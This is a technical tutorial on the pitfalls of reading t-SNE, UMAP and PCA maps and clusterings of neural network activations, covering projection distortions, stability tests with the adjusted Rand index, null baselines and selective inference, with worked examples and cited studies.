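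For round Gaussian groups in $d$ dimensions, Arora and colleagues conclude that their guarantee holds when the centres are about $d^{1/4}$ standard deviations apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For $d$ = 2,048, $d^{1/4}$ is only 6.7, but the omitted factors are large for datasets of ordinary size. By a rough calculation, two groups of 500 images in 2,048 dimensions meet the stated conditions only when their centres are nearly 90 standard deviations apart. The groups already separate almost perfectly at 10 standard deviations, so the guarantee excludes most of the cases a researcher would want it to cover.

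The proofs also concern an unusual version of the algorithm. Li and Mossel note that in the proofs the exaggeration factor grows in proportion to the number of points, while software uses a constant such as 12. Arora and colleagues analyse the map at the end of early exaggeration, but Li and Mossel found that it can change considerably after that.

Yang and colleagues tested the conditions on real and simulated data. Linderman and Steinerberger's condition sets a minimum affinity for every pair of points in the same cluster. In two standard image collections, 23% and 48% of these pairs fell below that minimum. Arora and colleagues' conditions failed for every dataset and every value of $\gamma$ that Yang and colleagues tried. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so t-SNE may still draw good maps of these datasets, but a researcher can rarely cite the theorems in support of a particular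 plot.

Even if a map separates the clusters correctly, the arrangement within each one may be meaningless. Li and Mossel sampled 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions, where the first coordinate is above 0.74 or below −0.74. t-SNE placed the caps in two separate clusters, but when the points were coloured by their second coordinate, the colours were mixed up within each cluster. Any subgroups a researcher saw within these clusters would have little relation to the data.

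Both kinds of proof establish that well-separated clusters in the activations will appear on the map. Someone reading a plot needs the reverse, that clusters on the map imply clusters in the activations, but Bergam and colleagues proved that no such guarantee can hold for the strength of the separation.

### Finding the step that lost a cluster

When a map lacks an expected cluster, it helps to know which step lost it. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) proposes using images with known labels to check the affinities before drawing the map. For each image, precision is the share of its affinity that goes to images with the same label. Recall measures how fully the image is connected to all the others with its label. Precision alone would favour very small neighbourhoods, which produce false clumps.

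For example, suppose an X-ray with a chest drain has 90% of its affinity with other X-rays with drains, but the map scatters them. The affinities contain the group, so the layout is at fault. This happened in Yang and colleagues' datasets, where the affinities formed clear blocks. If the X-ray has only 10% of its affinity with others with drains, no layout based on these affinities is likely to show the group, and the cause could be the perplexity, the distance measure or the network itself. The extra point at the mean of the two Gaussians caused a problem when the affinities were calculated, before the layout, because it took more than half of the affinity.

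The check requires labels, so it cannot reveal a group nobody has thought of. But it is quick, because the researcher can compare many perplexities or values of n_neighbors without drawing any maps.

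## Clustering a projection and reading it as evidence

Many researchers who draw a t-SNE or UMAP map then run k-means or HDBSCAN on its coordinates and report the clusters as groups in the activations. The clustering algorithm uses only those coordinates, so it treats a gap that the projection created the same way as a gap that exists in the activations.

If a projection moves six evenly spaced activations from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to 1, 2, 3, 14, 15 and 16, it opens a gap in the middle. K-means with k = 2 returns the same two clusters before and after the projection, but the average silhouette score rises from 0.51 to 0.90. The higher score correctly describes the map but overstates how well separated the clusters are in the activations.

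Counting the near neighbours in the activations that a cluster boundary separates is more informative than computing the score on the activations with the map's cluster labels. That score can be low even when the groups are real, as with the two groups in 2,048 dimensions, which scored only 0.01. Suppose a map splits the 100 photographs of a slowly turning horse after the 50th. In the activations, the ten nearest neighbours of photograph 50 are 45 to 49 and 51 to 55, so half of them are on the other side of the boundary. If the two groups were well separated, none of them would be.

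### A radio receiver with and without UMAP

Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, measured how much a projection can change the clusters. They mainly studied DeepRx, a network that decodes radio signals, so the results do not come from a vision model. They summarised the activations of 40,000 signals and clustered them with HDBSCAN, both directly and after reducing them to five dimensions with UMAP. The table gives results for two layers with a minimum cluster size of 5. Persistence is HDBSCAN's measure of a cluster's stability.

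| Layer | UMAP first? | Clusters | Signals in a cluster | Mean persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OUT-POST | Yes | 1,176 | 23,617 | 0.033 |
| OUT-POST | No | 139 | 18,580 | 0.0015 |
| B1-PRE | Yes | 1,014 | 19,211 | 0.028 |
| B1-PRE | No | 8 | 33,115 | 0.012 |

On the OUT-POST layer, Tuononen and colleagues found no clear physical meaning in the 1,176 clusters produced with UMAP, while some of the 139 produced without it corresponded to signals with especially high or low noise. A researcher who saw only the clustering statistics would prefer the version with UMAP, because it produced more clusters, put more signals into them and raised their persistence about twentyfold. On B1-PRE without UMAP, a single cluster held all but 52 of the clustered signals.

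The number of clusters found on the UMAP coordinates also changed erratically with the minimum cluster size. On B1-PRE, minimum sizes of 7, 9 and 11 gave 579, 2 and 236 clusters. Without UMAP, the same sizes gave 10, 6 and 2.

Tuononen and colleagues suspect that UMAP split a continuous structure into pieces. They think the activations vary smoothly with the signal-to-noise ratio, as the processing in a traditional receiver does. This explanation is plausible, but they did not directly test whether UMAP caused the split, and part of their evidence for the smooth structure is itself a two-dimensional UMAP plot.

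Their results also show why people project first. HDBSCAN labelled all 40,000 signals as noise when they ran it on the raw OUT-POST activations, but found 473 clusters when they applied UMAP first. When they clustered ImageNet photographs using a ResNet-50 without UMAP, an established version of the method left 73% to 95% of the images unclustered.

### The case for projecting first

*An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-documented case for using UMAP before clustering. The researchers clustered activations from vision models trained on ImageNet, some with labels and some self-supervised, for 26 image datasets, including bird species, tumour tissue and satellite photographs. They measured success by adjusted mutual information (AMI).

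To choose a method, they compared unreduced activations with reductions by PCA, UMAP and PaCMAP, a relative of UMAP. UMAP gave the highest AMI for most trained networks and most clustering algorithms. The number of dimensions made little difference between 5 and 200, and they chose 50. But spectral clustering did better with PCA or no reduction, since it already builds its own neighbour graph. They recommend UMAP followed by Ward's method.

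They made this comparison on the ImageNet images used to train the networks, then applied the best settings to the other datasets without retuning. So the evidence that UMAP beats the alternatives is strongest for training images. The comparison also tested UMAP as a step before clustering, in 5 to 200 dimensions, so it gives little support for reading a two-dimensional map by eye.

I don't think the two studies conflict, a reader might say, and there is a reasonable explanation for the difference.

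ImageNet photographs show distinct kinds of object, and a network trained on whole images probably forms groups of them. Pulling neighbours together makes those groups easier to find. The receiver's signals, however, seem to vary along a continuous scale, and pulling neighbours together can break it into clumps. A researcher exploring unfamiliar activations usually doesn't know which case applies.

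PCA usually worked better than UMAP for raw pixels, untrained networks and MAE (a network trained to fill in missing parts of images). So if a researcher applies UMAP to both a trained and an untrained network, some of the trained network's advantage may come from the projection.

Lowe and colleagues also found that the silhouette score correlates more closely with AMI when they compute it on the UMAP coordinates. They suggest using it in place of AMI when there are no labels. This finding is compatible with the six-point example, because a score can be useful for ranking datasets and networks without measuring how far apart the groups are in the activations. But every dataset in their benchmark had classes, so we can't tell from the correlation how useful the score would be on data without groups. They warn that it may also fail for networks in the middle of training.

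### What PCA drops and what it puts first

PCA is safer than t-SNE and UMAP in one respect, because a gap on a PCA map is also a gap in the activations, provided nobody has rescaled the axes. Dropping components only removes terms from each squared distance, so no two points can be farther apart on the map than in the activations.

Its main danger is hiding groups, and rare groups are the most exposed. If a share $p$ of the images lies $D$ away from the rest along one direction, the separation adds

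$$p(1-p)D^2$$

to the variance in that direction. Suppose 5% of X-rays show a drain, the two groups are 6 standard deviations apart, and each has variance 1. The variance along that direction is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 2.7. If 50 other, uncorrelated directions have a variance of 3 or more, a researcher who keeps 50 components loses the group entirely, although a boundary midway between the centres would misplace only about 0.1% of the images. With equally large groups the variance would be 10, and the direction might well survive. Any t-SNE or UMAP map made from the 50 components inherits the loss.

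The components that PCA keeps may also reflect an uninteresting property, such as the length of the activations. Suppose two kinds of image have activations in the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and half the activations of each kind have length 10 and half have length 30. The four possible activations are (8, 6), (24, 18), (6, 8) and (18, 24). The first principal component runs along the diagonal and holds 91% of the variance, but its value depends only on length. Only the second component distinguishes the two kinds of image. K-means with k = 2 separates short activations from long ones.

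The length of an activation vector can depend on the image's brightness. In a network of convolutions and ReLU units (which set negative values to zero) with no bias or normalisation terms, doubling every pixel value doubles every activation. Real networks have such terms, so their activation lengths follow brightness less closely. An easy check is to plot the first component against each image's mean brightness and activation length. Scaling the activations to unit length removes the problem in this example, but it would not if brightness also changed their direction.

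### Activation atlases

An activation atlas replaces the dots on a map with pictures. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, built theirs for InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet:

1. Run one million training images through the network and keep the activation of one random patch from each.
2. Project the activations to two dimensions with UMAP.
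3. Draw a grid over the map and average the original activations in each cell.
4. For each average, use optimisation to generate an image that produces a similar activation.
5. Label the cell with the class that its activations most support, according to a linear approximation.

The result looks continuous, with animal heads in one region and fruit or text in others. But each picture represents the average activation of the patches in its cell, which may match no actual patch. If half the patches in a cell have the activation (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), the picture represents (0.5, 0.5). If a cell holds 490 patches of fur and 10 of watermarks, the watermarks contribute 2% of the average and will probably be invisible. Carter and colleagues compare the grid size to the bin width of a histogram and acknowledge that a bad choice can hide important features.

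They also tried k-means and other clustering algorithms in place of the grid. Clustering would have guaranteed that each average lay close to a group of activations, but they preferred the grid, partly because the pictures from cluster centres were subjectively worse and harder to interpret. That is a sensible criterion for a browsing tool, but a weak one for deciding what structure the activations have.

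Carter and colleagues observe that the people in the atlas have fairly uniform skin colour, and suspect that this reflects the images in ImageNet. It may, but averaging many patches would also tend to make the pictures uniform, even if the underlying activations varied. They also point out that atlases of even slightly different models are hard to compare, so comparing atlases from networks with different training sets would not easily settle the question.

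They did test some hypotheses suggested by the atlas, using altered photographs as evidence. The atlas for the class "great white shark" contained a picture resembling a baseball, so they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". Across ten such patches, each tested on 1,000 images, the answer changed to the intended class about two times in five.

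### How researchers read maps in practice

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that used dimensionality reduction in tools for exploring data. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, and 44% of all the papers gave no specific reason for their choice of method. Drawing on earlier experiments, Jeon and colleagues sorted the uses into two groups:

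- Finding neighbours, outliers and clusters suits t-SNE and UMAP.
- Judging distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters, or how well known classes separate suits PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all pairwise distances.

Papers with aims from the first group mostly used a suitable method, but papers with aims from the second did so much less often. This pattern persisted after well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared in 2016 and 2019. Judging class separation is especially relevant here because researchers often use a t-SNE plot coloured by class to show what a classifier has learned.

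The review's division of uses into proper and improper is open to dispute. Jeon and colleagues count finding outliers as a proper use of t-SNE, largely because people did well at it in a user study, but Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show extreme outliers as extreme. If the review had counted this use as improper, it would have found more misuse.

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods and eight who study them. They attribute the misuse mainly to a poor understanding of the methods, and report that several users regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism". They propose, somewhat reluctantly, letting software choose the projection.

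In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted citations in 21,249 papers and closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They found that misinterpretation was common, particularly in the conclusions people drew from the plots. They also describe a habit of checking that a map shows the expected groups and then using the same map to look for new ones. Finding the expected groups gives less support to the new ones than it seems to. In Li and Mossel's example, t-SNE correctly separated the two caps of a sphere but scrambled the arrangement within each.

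Neither review sampled studies of vision models as such, so how common these errors are in that field remains unknown.

### The dispute over two-dimensional maps

Researchers in single-cell biology have disagreed sharply about whether such maps are useful. In their data, each point is a cell described by the activity of its genes. Chari and Pachter argued in 2023 that t-SNE and UMAP distort these data so badly that forcing the cells into the shape of an elephant would be about as informative. Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in 2024 that this conclusion relied on unsuitable measures of quality. They found that t-SNE and UMAP kept neighbours and known cell types together far better than the elephant did.

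Despite the tone of the dispute, both sides agree that the width of a gap on a map is not a measurement. Lause and colleagues do not claim that the maps preserve distances, and Jeon and colleagues cite the Lause paper as evidence against using t-SNE and UMAP to study how clusters are arranged. They disagree about whether a map is a reasonable place to start exploring. Lause and colleagues accept it as a guide to which cells are neighbours and which cell types form coherent groups.

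Biologists can often check a clump of cells against known marker genes, but someone who finds an unexpected clump on a map of image activations rarely has such an independent check. They have to return to the activations and the images to find out whether the group exists.

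## Stability tests

A researcher can check an unexpected group by repeating the analysis with a change that should not matter and seeing whether the group reappears. The change can be to the algorithm's random seed or settings, the sample of images, or the training run that produced the network. Changing the seed is the weakest of these tests, and retraining the network is the strongest but takes the most computation.

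### Measuring agreement between clusterings

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 3 in the next. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids this problem by counting pairs of images. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of images in cluster $i$ of the first clustering and cluster $j$ of the second, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the cluster sizes. A set of $m$ images contains $\binom{m}{2}=m(m-1)/2$ pairs. With

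$$S=\sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2},\quad A=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2},\quad B=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2},\quad E=\frac{AB}{\binom{n}{2}},$$

the index is

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\frac12(A+B)-E}.$$

$S$ counts the pairs that both clusterings put together, and $E$ is the number expected by chance.

Suppose one run divides eight images into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, and another into {1, 2, 3, 5} and {4, 6, 7, 8}. Then $S$ = 3 + 3 = 6, $A$ = $B$ = 12 and $E$ = 144/28 = 5.14, so the ARI is 0.86/6.86, or 0.13, even though only two images changed clusters. When the same fraction of images moves, the ARI is only slightly higher with more images. For two large clusters of equal size, it is about 0.64 when 90% of the images stay in the same cluster and 0.25 when 75% do.

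The ARI can be high even when a small cluster is lost. Suppose one run gives 50 X-rays with chest drains their own cluster and splits the other 950 into two equal clusters. A second run puts the drain images in one of the large clusters and splits 50 ordinary images off the other. The ARI is still 0.82. Clusters are therefore worth comparing individually, by matching each with its closest counterpart in the other run and dividing the number of images the two share by the number in at least one of them. This ratio is about 0.90 for the two large clusters and 0.10 for the drain cluster.

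### Changing the seed, the images and the settings

To test the effect of the seed, a researcher runs k-means on the same activations from, say, 20 random sets of starting centres and averages the ARI over all 190 pairs of runs. Runs can differ because k-means may stop at a partition that is not the best one. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg, 2009) reports that when groups are well separated, the result depends essentially on how many starting centres fall in each group. With two equal groups and k = 3, one group gets two centres, and k-means splits it. Two runs that split different groups have an ARI of 0.47. If each group is equally likely to be split, the average over many runs is about 0.73.

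High agreement between seeds is weak evidence that clusters are real, since the data and settings stay the same. Ward's method has no random seed, so it returns the same clusters every time it runs on the same data, even if the data are pure noise.

For the sample of images, the general procedure in von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, is as follows:

1. Make many altered versions of the dataset, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding noise.
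2. Cluster each version with the same algorithm and the same k.
3. Compare every pair of clusterings and average the results.

Two random subsamples that each contain 80% of 1,000 images share about 640, and the researcher computes the ARI on those. Comparing two separate halves is stricter. The halves share no images, so the researcher first has to extend each clustering to the other half, which in k-means is done by assigning every image to the nearest centre. Subsample size also matters, because very small subsamples can destroy real groups, while clusterings of subsamples that leave out almost nothing will agree whatever the data look like.

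When testing stability with vision models, it is better to resample whole photographs or patients than individual patches or X-rays. Neighbouring patches of one photograph are often near copies, as are repeated X-rays of one patient, and agreement will be too high if near copies end up in both halves of the data.

Testing the settings means repeating the analysis with a different k, distance measure, layer or perplexity, preferably one at a time and then in combination. A low ARI needs careful interpretation here, because compatible results can also produce one. If k = 4 returns two dog breeds and two cat breeds, all equally common, and k = 2 returns dogs and cats, the results are compatible but their ARI is only 0.5. It is more informative to check whether each small cluster lies inside one large cluster. Disagreement between layers may also be genuine, because a network computes different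 things at different depths. Disagreement between Euclidean and cosine distance on the same layer is more worrying if the researcher had no reason to prefer one of them.

### Retraining the network

The coordinates of two networks trained separately on the same data do not correspond, so comparing their activations number by number is meaningless. But a researcher can cluster the same images using each network's activations and compute the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the two sets of clusters.

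Nguyen and Kornblith did this with their networks trained only on broad categories. These categories, called superclasses, come from the BREEDS benchmark. WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy, groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". BREEDS changes this hierarchy so that classes in the same category have something visual in common. Besides the dataset with 13 superclasses described earlier, which include birds, garments and furniture, they used datasets with 17 and 26.

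One study ran Ward's method within each superclass at many layers and used adjusted mutual information (AMI) to compare the clusters with the ImageNet classes. It did this for three training runs that differed only in their random seed.

The AMI followed nearly the same profile across layers in all three runs. Yet the ARI between the runs' clusters was low at most layers for both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For example, the four clusters of balls from one ResNet-50 would have been sorted differently in the next.

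These two results are compatible because two clusterings can match the classes equally well while making different mistakes. For example, two networks might each put 70% of the images from two equally common classes in the cluster for their class, with independent errors. Each clustering would have an AMI of about 0.12 with the classes, but the two would agree on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the images, giving an ARI of about 0.03 between them. Getting the same AMI from a repeated training run therefore does not show that the same images group together.

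However, agreement between runs in VGG-16 tended to be highest at the first convolutional layer, where the clusters matched the ImageNet classes poorly. Early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, which most training runs learn in much the same way. In ResNet-50, agreement was relatively high near both ends of the network. Agreement in the last layers was also high when the superclasses were random mixtures of unrelated classes, as was the AMI.

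The clustering step may have contributed to the low agreement, even though Ward's method has no random seed and the images were the same in every run. Ward's method never undoes a merge, so a small difference between two networks can change an early merge and everything that follows from it. Clustering subsamples of the images with a single network would help to separate this effect from differences in what the networks learned. If those clusterings agreed no better than the training runs did, the low ARI would be poor evidence that the networks had learned different things.

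A cluster found in one network is weak evidence about the network's training data unless it also appears in other networks trained on the same data. Many published models come from a single run. A researcher could instead compare versions saved late in that run, but these share a history, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Nguyen and Kornblith found that AMI also fluctuated during training in most cases, so the choice of saved version is another setting to vary. Their comparison between runs used supervised convolutional networks, so it doesn't show how consistent self-supervised transformers such as DINOv2 would be.

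### Why stable clusters can be wrong

Many researchers choose k by looking for the most stable result. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) shows why this can fail. Suppose an algorithm always finds the partition into k clusters with the lowest $W$, and the underlying distribution has a single best partition. As the sample grows, the $W$ of each partition, divided by the number of images, approaches its value for the whole distribution. The best partition of any large sample is then close to the best partition of the distribution, so two large samples give nearly the same clusters, whether or not k is right. For example, when data are spread evenly over an interval, k-means cuts the interval into k equal pieces and is stable at every k.

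K-means can split data consistently even when they form a single group. Suppose the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 1 in another. With k = 2, cutting across the long direction lowers $W$ nine times as much as cutting across the short one, so k-means cuts the group through its centre at nearly the same place every time. Under a large-sample approximation, the boundaries from two independent samples of 1,000 images put about 2% of the images on different sides, and the average ARI is 0.91. With 10,000 images per sample, the ARI rises to 0.97.

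If the standard deviation is 1 in both directions, every cut through the centre is equally good, and the direction of the chosen cut depends on the sample. The average ARI for two large samples is then 1/3. Both datasets contain one group, so the difference in stability comes entirely from the symmetry of the round dataset.

Ben-David and colleagues also give an example in which a tiny change in the data makes a wrong k stable. The points lie evenly on two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and k is 3. If each interval holds half the data, splitting either one is equally good, so the result is unstable. If the left interval holds slightly less, splitting the right one is best. If the left holds 49%, k-means would still split it in about a third of samples of 1,000 points, but in almost no samples of 100,000. Collecting more data therefore makes the three clusters stable, although there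 are only two groups.

"A Sober Look at Clustering Stability" concludes that stability is not well suited to finding the number of clusters. In her 2010 overview, von Luxburg takes a milder view. The paper's theorem assumes an algorithm that always finds the best partition, whereas real k-means often stops short of it. When k is too large, runs with different starting centres then tend to split different groups, and their disagreement shows that k is too large. She also notes that any remaining disagreement can shrink at different speeds for different k as the sample grows, so comparing values of k may still be informative.

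Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) prove an upper limit on instability that depends on the share of the data close to the cluster boundaries. Strong instability therefore suggests that a boundary runs through a dense region. The reverse does not hold in general, because a boundary can pass through a dense region and hardly move. Von Luxburg considers the 2008 paper's counterexamples artificial, but the elongated Gaussian is an ordinary case, and a cut through its densest part gives an ARI above 0.9.

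### Consensus clustering

Consensus clustering, which is popular in genomics, extends the sample test by clustering many subsamples. For each pair of images, it records the share of runs containing both that put them in the same cluster. Pairs with a rate near 1 belong together, and a table of the rates, sorted by cluster, shows clean blocks if the clusters are stable.

The blocks also appear when the data have no groups. For the elongated Gaussian with 1,000 images and subsamples of 80%, the boundary moves so little that about 96% of the images almost never change sides. Nearly every rate is therefore close to 0 or 1, and the table shows two clean blocks. In genomics simulations, consensus clustering has also divided random data from a single group into apparently stable clusters at several values of k. John, Watson and colleagues (2020) report in *M3C* that the widely used version of the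 method is biased towards large k and gives many false positives. They propose comparing the method's results with those from simulated reference data.

### Why real structure can be unstable

Activations can have structure even when clustering runs agree poorly. For example, a network's activations for photographs of a horse from every side might lie evenly around a circle, in order of the horse's direction. The network would have learned direction perfectly, but k-means with k = 4 would cut the circle into quarters, and nothing determines where the first cut goes. If its position is random, the average ARI between two runs is 0.56. The clusters are arbitrary, but plotting the activations against the horse's direction would reveal the circle.

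A poor choice of k can also make well-separated groups look unstable. In the example with two groups and three clusters, k was too large, and the average ARI was 0.73 even though no cluster ever mixed the two groups. A k that is too small can reduce agreement to chance level. If four equal groups sit at the corners of a square and k is 2, one sample may be split into top and bottom and the next into left and right, which gives an ARI of about 0 between the two clusterings.

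The test itself may also remove a group. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 30 can find a group of 50 drain images in the full dataset, but a random half contains only about 25 of them, so the group will usually disappear from both halves. Reducing the minimum cluster size in proportion to the subsample's size avoids this.

### Checking a projection

The same tests apply to maps, but repeated t-SNE runs that start from the same PCA layout give almost the same map whether or not it is faithful. Resampling the images is more informative. DynamicViz samples the dataset with replacement many times, makes a map of each sample and measures how much each point's distances to its neighbours vary across the maps.

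Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, look for places where a map separates activations that lie close together. They fix the points of a finished map, add one new activation at the position with the lowest loss, and track how its point moves as they gradually change the activation. In a t-SNE map of 500 points from two overlapping Gaussians, they moved the activation along the line between the two centres. Its point jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way along. Images with intermediate activations therefore end up at the edge of one cluster or the other, and the gap between the clusters makes the groups look more distinct than they are.

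They derive two scores for each point, neither of which needs labels:

- The perturbation score is the distance the point moves on the map when its activation changes by a moderate amount. A high score marks a point whose place in a cluster is doubtful.
- The singularity score measures sensitivity to a tiny change. It is the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If that eigenvalue is small, the loss is nearly flat in one direction, and the point can easily slide.

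High singularity scores scattered across a map are a sign of false clumps caused by too low a perplexity. Liu and colleagues recommend raising the perplexity until the highest scores no longer fall quickly. This is an elbow rule and, like the one for choosing k, it leaves some room for judgement.

One test of the perturbation score used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The map showed the network's activations for CIFAR-10 test images and for photographs of textures, which it had not been trained on. Some textures landed inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars. Within these three clusters, a misplaced texture had a higher score than a CIFAR-10 image in about 75% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Kernel PCA, a standard method for finding unusual points, reached 70%. The score is therefore useful for choosing which images to inspect,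 but it will miss many misplaced ones.

The scores rest on the assumption that adding one point hardly moves the others. Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting single points from datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 points, and the maps changed by only about 3% to 7%. But the assumption fails in an example from Bergam and colleagues, where adding one point at the mean made two clusters disappear. The scores are therefore least trustworthy when the distances between activations are all nearly equal.

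Different reliability checks can also lead to different maps. On a dataset of mouse brain cells, the singularity score led to a perplexity of 95, DynamicViz to 10, and EMBEDR, which tests whether a map preserves each point's neighbours better than chance, to 145. The map at perplexity 10 had many small clumps that the other two lacked. Someone who had used only DynamicViz might have reported the clumps as cell types.

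A simpler check is to compare each image's neighbours on the map with its neighbours in the activations. If an image has ten near neighbours in the activations, and the 20 nearest points on the map include eight of them, recall is 0.8 and precision is 0.4. Low precision means the map has brought unrelated images together, and low recall means it has separated neighbours. Van der Hoorn and colleagues object that many such measures depend on the number of neighbours chosen, and that it is unclear whether this number should match the perplexity. Their own versions of precision and recall avoid the problem by comparing the affinities with known labels. An unexpected cluster has no labels, but a researcher can compute the neighbour version for several numbers of neighbours and check whether the cluster's images keep their neighbours each time.

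## Null baselines

A cluster can reappear with every seed and in every subsample and still be half of a single group, as in the elongated Gaussian example. A null baseline can expose this. The researcher repeats the analysis on data or a network known to lack the claimed structure and checks whether the result looks any different. The baseline is simulated data without groups for the grouping claim and an untrained network for the training claim.

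### Simulated data without groups

The usual null baseline is a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, so its variance matches theirs in every direction. If k-means separates points sampled from this Gaussian about as well as the real ones, the clusters are no evidence of groups. Matching the covariance matters because a long, thin group splits more cleanly than a round one. Uniform data in a square box are not elongated, which is why the gap statistic found two groups in a single diagonal streak when it used such data as the baseline.

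SigClust, which Liu, Hayes and colleagues published in 2008, turns this comparison into a test for two clusters. Its statistic, the cluster index, is $W$ for two clusters divided by $W$ for one, so a low value means a clean split. The researcher computes the index for the activations and for, say, 1,000 datasets simulated from the matched Gaussian. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose index is at least as low as that of the activations.

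This comparison can detect groups that the elbow rule and the silhouette score miss. In the earlier example of two equal groups in 2,048 dimensions, the correct split lowers $W$ by only 1.2%. The matched Gaussian has a variance of 26 along the line between the centres and 2,073 in total. Its best split removes 64% of the 26, or 0.8% of the total. Both reductions are small, but with enough images the simulated datasets would almost never reach 1.2%.

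The covariance is hard to estimate from few images. The 196 patch vectors of one photograph have no variance in at least 189 of their 384 dimensions, and the variance estimates tend to be too high in the directions where they are largest. SigClust deals with this by assuming that most directions contain only background noise of equal variance, which may not be true of a vision network's vectors.

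A low p-value also means only that a single Gaussian fits badly. If the activations for the 100 photographs of a turning horse lay evenly along a line, their cluster index would be 0.25. A sample of 100 points from a Gaussian has an index of about 0.36, give or take 0.03, so SigClust would reject the single Gaussian even though the line has no gap.

The dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan introduced in 1985, avoids this mistake by testing for more than one peak. It needs a single number per image. It computes the cumulative distribution of these numbers (the share of images below each value) and measures the largest distance between that curve and the closest cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution. Evenly spaced values count as having one peak, so the turning horse gives no significant result. The test can miss real groups, though, because two equal Gaussian groups of the same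 width form a single peak unless their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart.

Because activations have many coordinates, the researcher must choose a direction to measure along. The obvious choice, the line between two cluster centres, can produce two peaks even when the data have no clusters. Suppose 200 images have activations that are Gaussian noise in 2,048 dimensions, and the researcher divides them at random into two halves. The means of the halves differ slightly in every dimension, and these differences add up to a distance of about $\sqrt{2{,}048\times 2/100}=6.4$. The halves are therefore 6.4 standard deviations apart along the line between their means, with a clear gap between them. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the direction using some of the images and running the dip test on the rest, which in this example would show one peak.

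### Testing clusters on the data that defined them

Researchers who find two clusters often test whether the clusters differ, for example with a t-test. A t-test assumes that someone fixed the groups before looking at the measurements. K-means uses the measurements to form groups that are far apart, so the test will find a difference whether or not the data contain real groups.

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 values from a standard Gaussian, and k-means splits them at zero. The two halves have means of about −0.80 and 0.80, and each has a variance of 1 − 2/π = 0.363. With 500 values in each half,

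$$t=\frac{1.596}{\sqrt{0.363/500+0.363/500}}\approx 42.$$

A $t$ value above 2 usually counts as significant. A value of 42 corresponds to a p-value with more than 200 zeros after the decimal point, yet the data form a single group. More data make the error worse, because $t$ grows with the square root of the sample size. With 10,000 values, $t$ would be about 132.

Researchers in single-cell biology often make the mistake of clustering cells to find candidate cell types, then testing the types for differences on the same cells, according to *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020). Seurat, a leading software package in the field, runs such tests with a warning to interpret the p-values cautiously.

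Ordinary sample splitting also fails. Suppose the researcher clusters 500 of the values, assigns each of the other 500 to the nearer centre, and runs the t-test on the second 500. The boundary is still near zero, so the second half also divides into low values and high values, and $t$ is about 30. The test fails because each held-out value is still assigned to a group based on its own size, even though it had no influence on the boundary. Gao and colleagues demonstrated the same failure on 2,000 simulated datasets without groups.

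Splitting the data does work if researchers group the held-out images by something other than their activations. For example, a researcher who notices chest drains in one cluster could ask a radiologist to identify which X-rays in a new set show drains, then test whether activations differ between the X-rays with and without them.

A researcher can also legitimately test a property that played no part in the clustering, such as whether drains are more frequent in one cluster than in the other. If drains were unrelated to the activations, they would be about equally frequent on both sides of any boundary. Fresh images still help, because someone who checks 50 properties on the original images will probably find one that differs by chance. But neither test can show a gap between the groups, because even the "dark" and "bright" halves of a single Gaussian differ in brightness.

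### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues correct the p-value by comparing the observed difference only with datasets that would have produced the same clusters. In their model, each image has its own true mean, and its activation is that mean plus Gaussian noise. The noise is independent between images and has a known standard deviation $\sigma$, the same in every direction. The null hypothesis is that the true means have the same average in both clusters. The test has four steps:

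1. Measure the distance $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ between the two cluster means.
2. Slide the clusters together or apart along the line between their means, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Find the set $S$ of distances at which the algorithm still returns the same two clusters.
4. Compute the p-value

$$p=P(\phi\ge\phi_{\text{obs}}\mid\phi\in S).$$

Here $\phi$ is $\sigma\sqrt{1/n_1+1/n_2}$ times the length of a vector of independent standard Gaussian values, one for each dimension.

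For the 1,000 values split at zero, the observed distance is 1.596, and $\phi$ has a scale of only 0.063. A test that ignored the clustering would give a p-value of practically zero. But many values lie right next to the boundary, so sliding the halves together by only 0.0025 typically pushes one of them across. $S$ therefore begins at about 1.5935. The p-value is the probability that $\phi$ reaches 1.596 given that it is at least 1.5935, which is about 0.37, so the test correctly finds no significant difference. With two real groups 10 standard deviations apart, the clusters could slide almost 4 towards each other before any value crossed, and the p-value would be practically zero.

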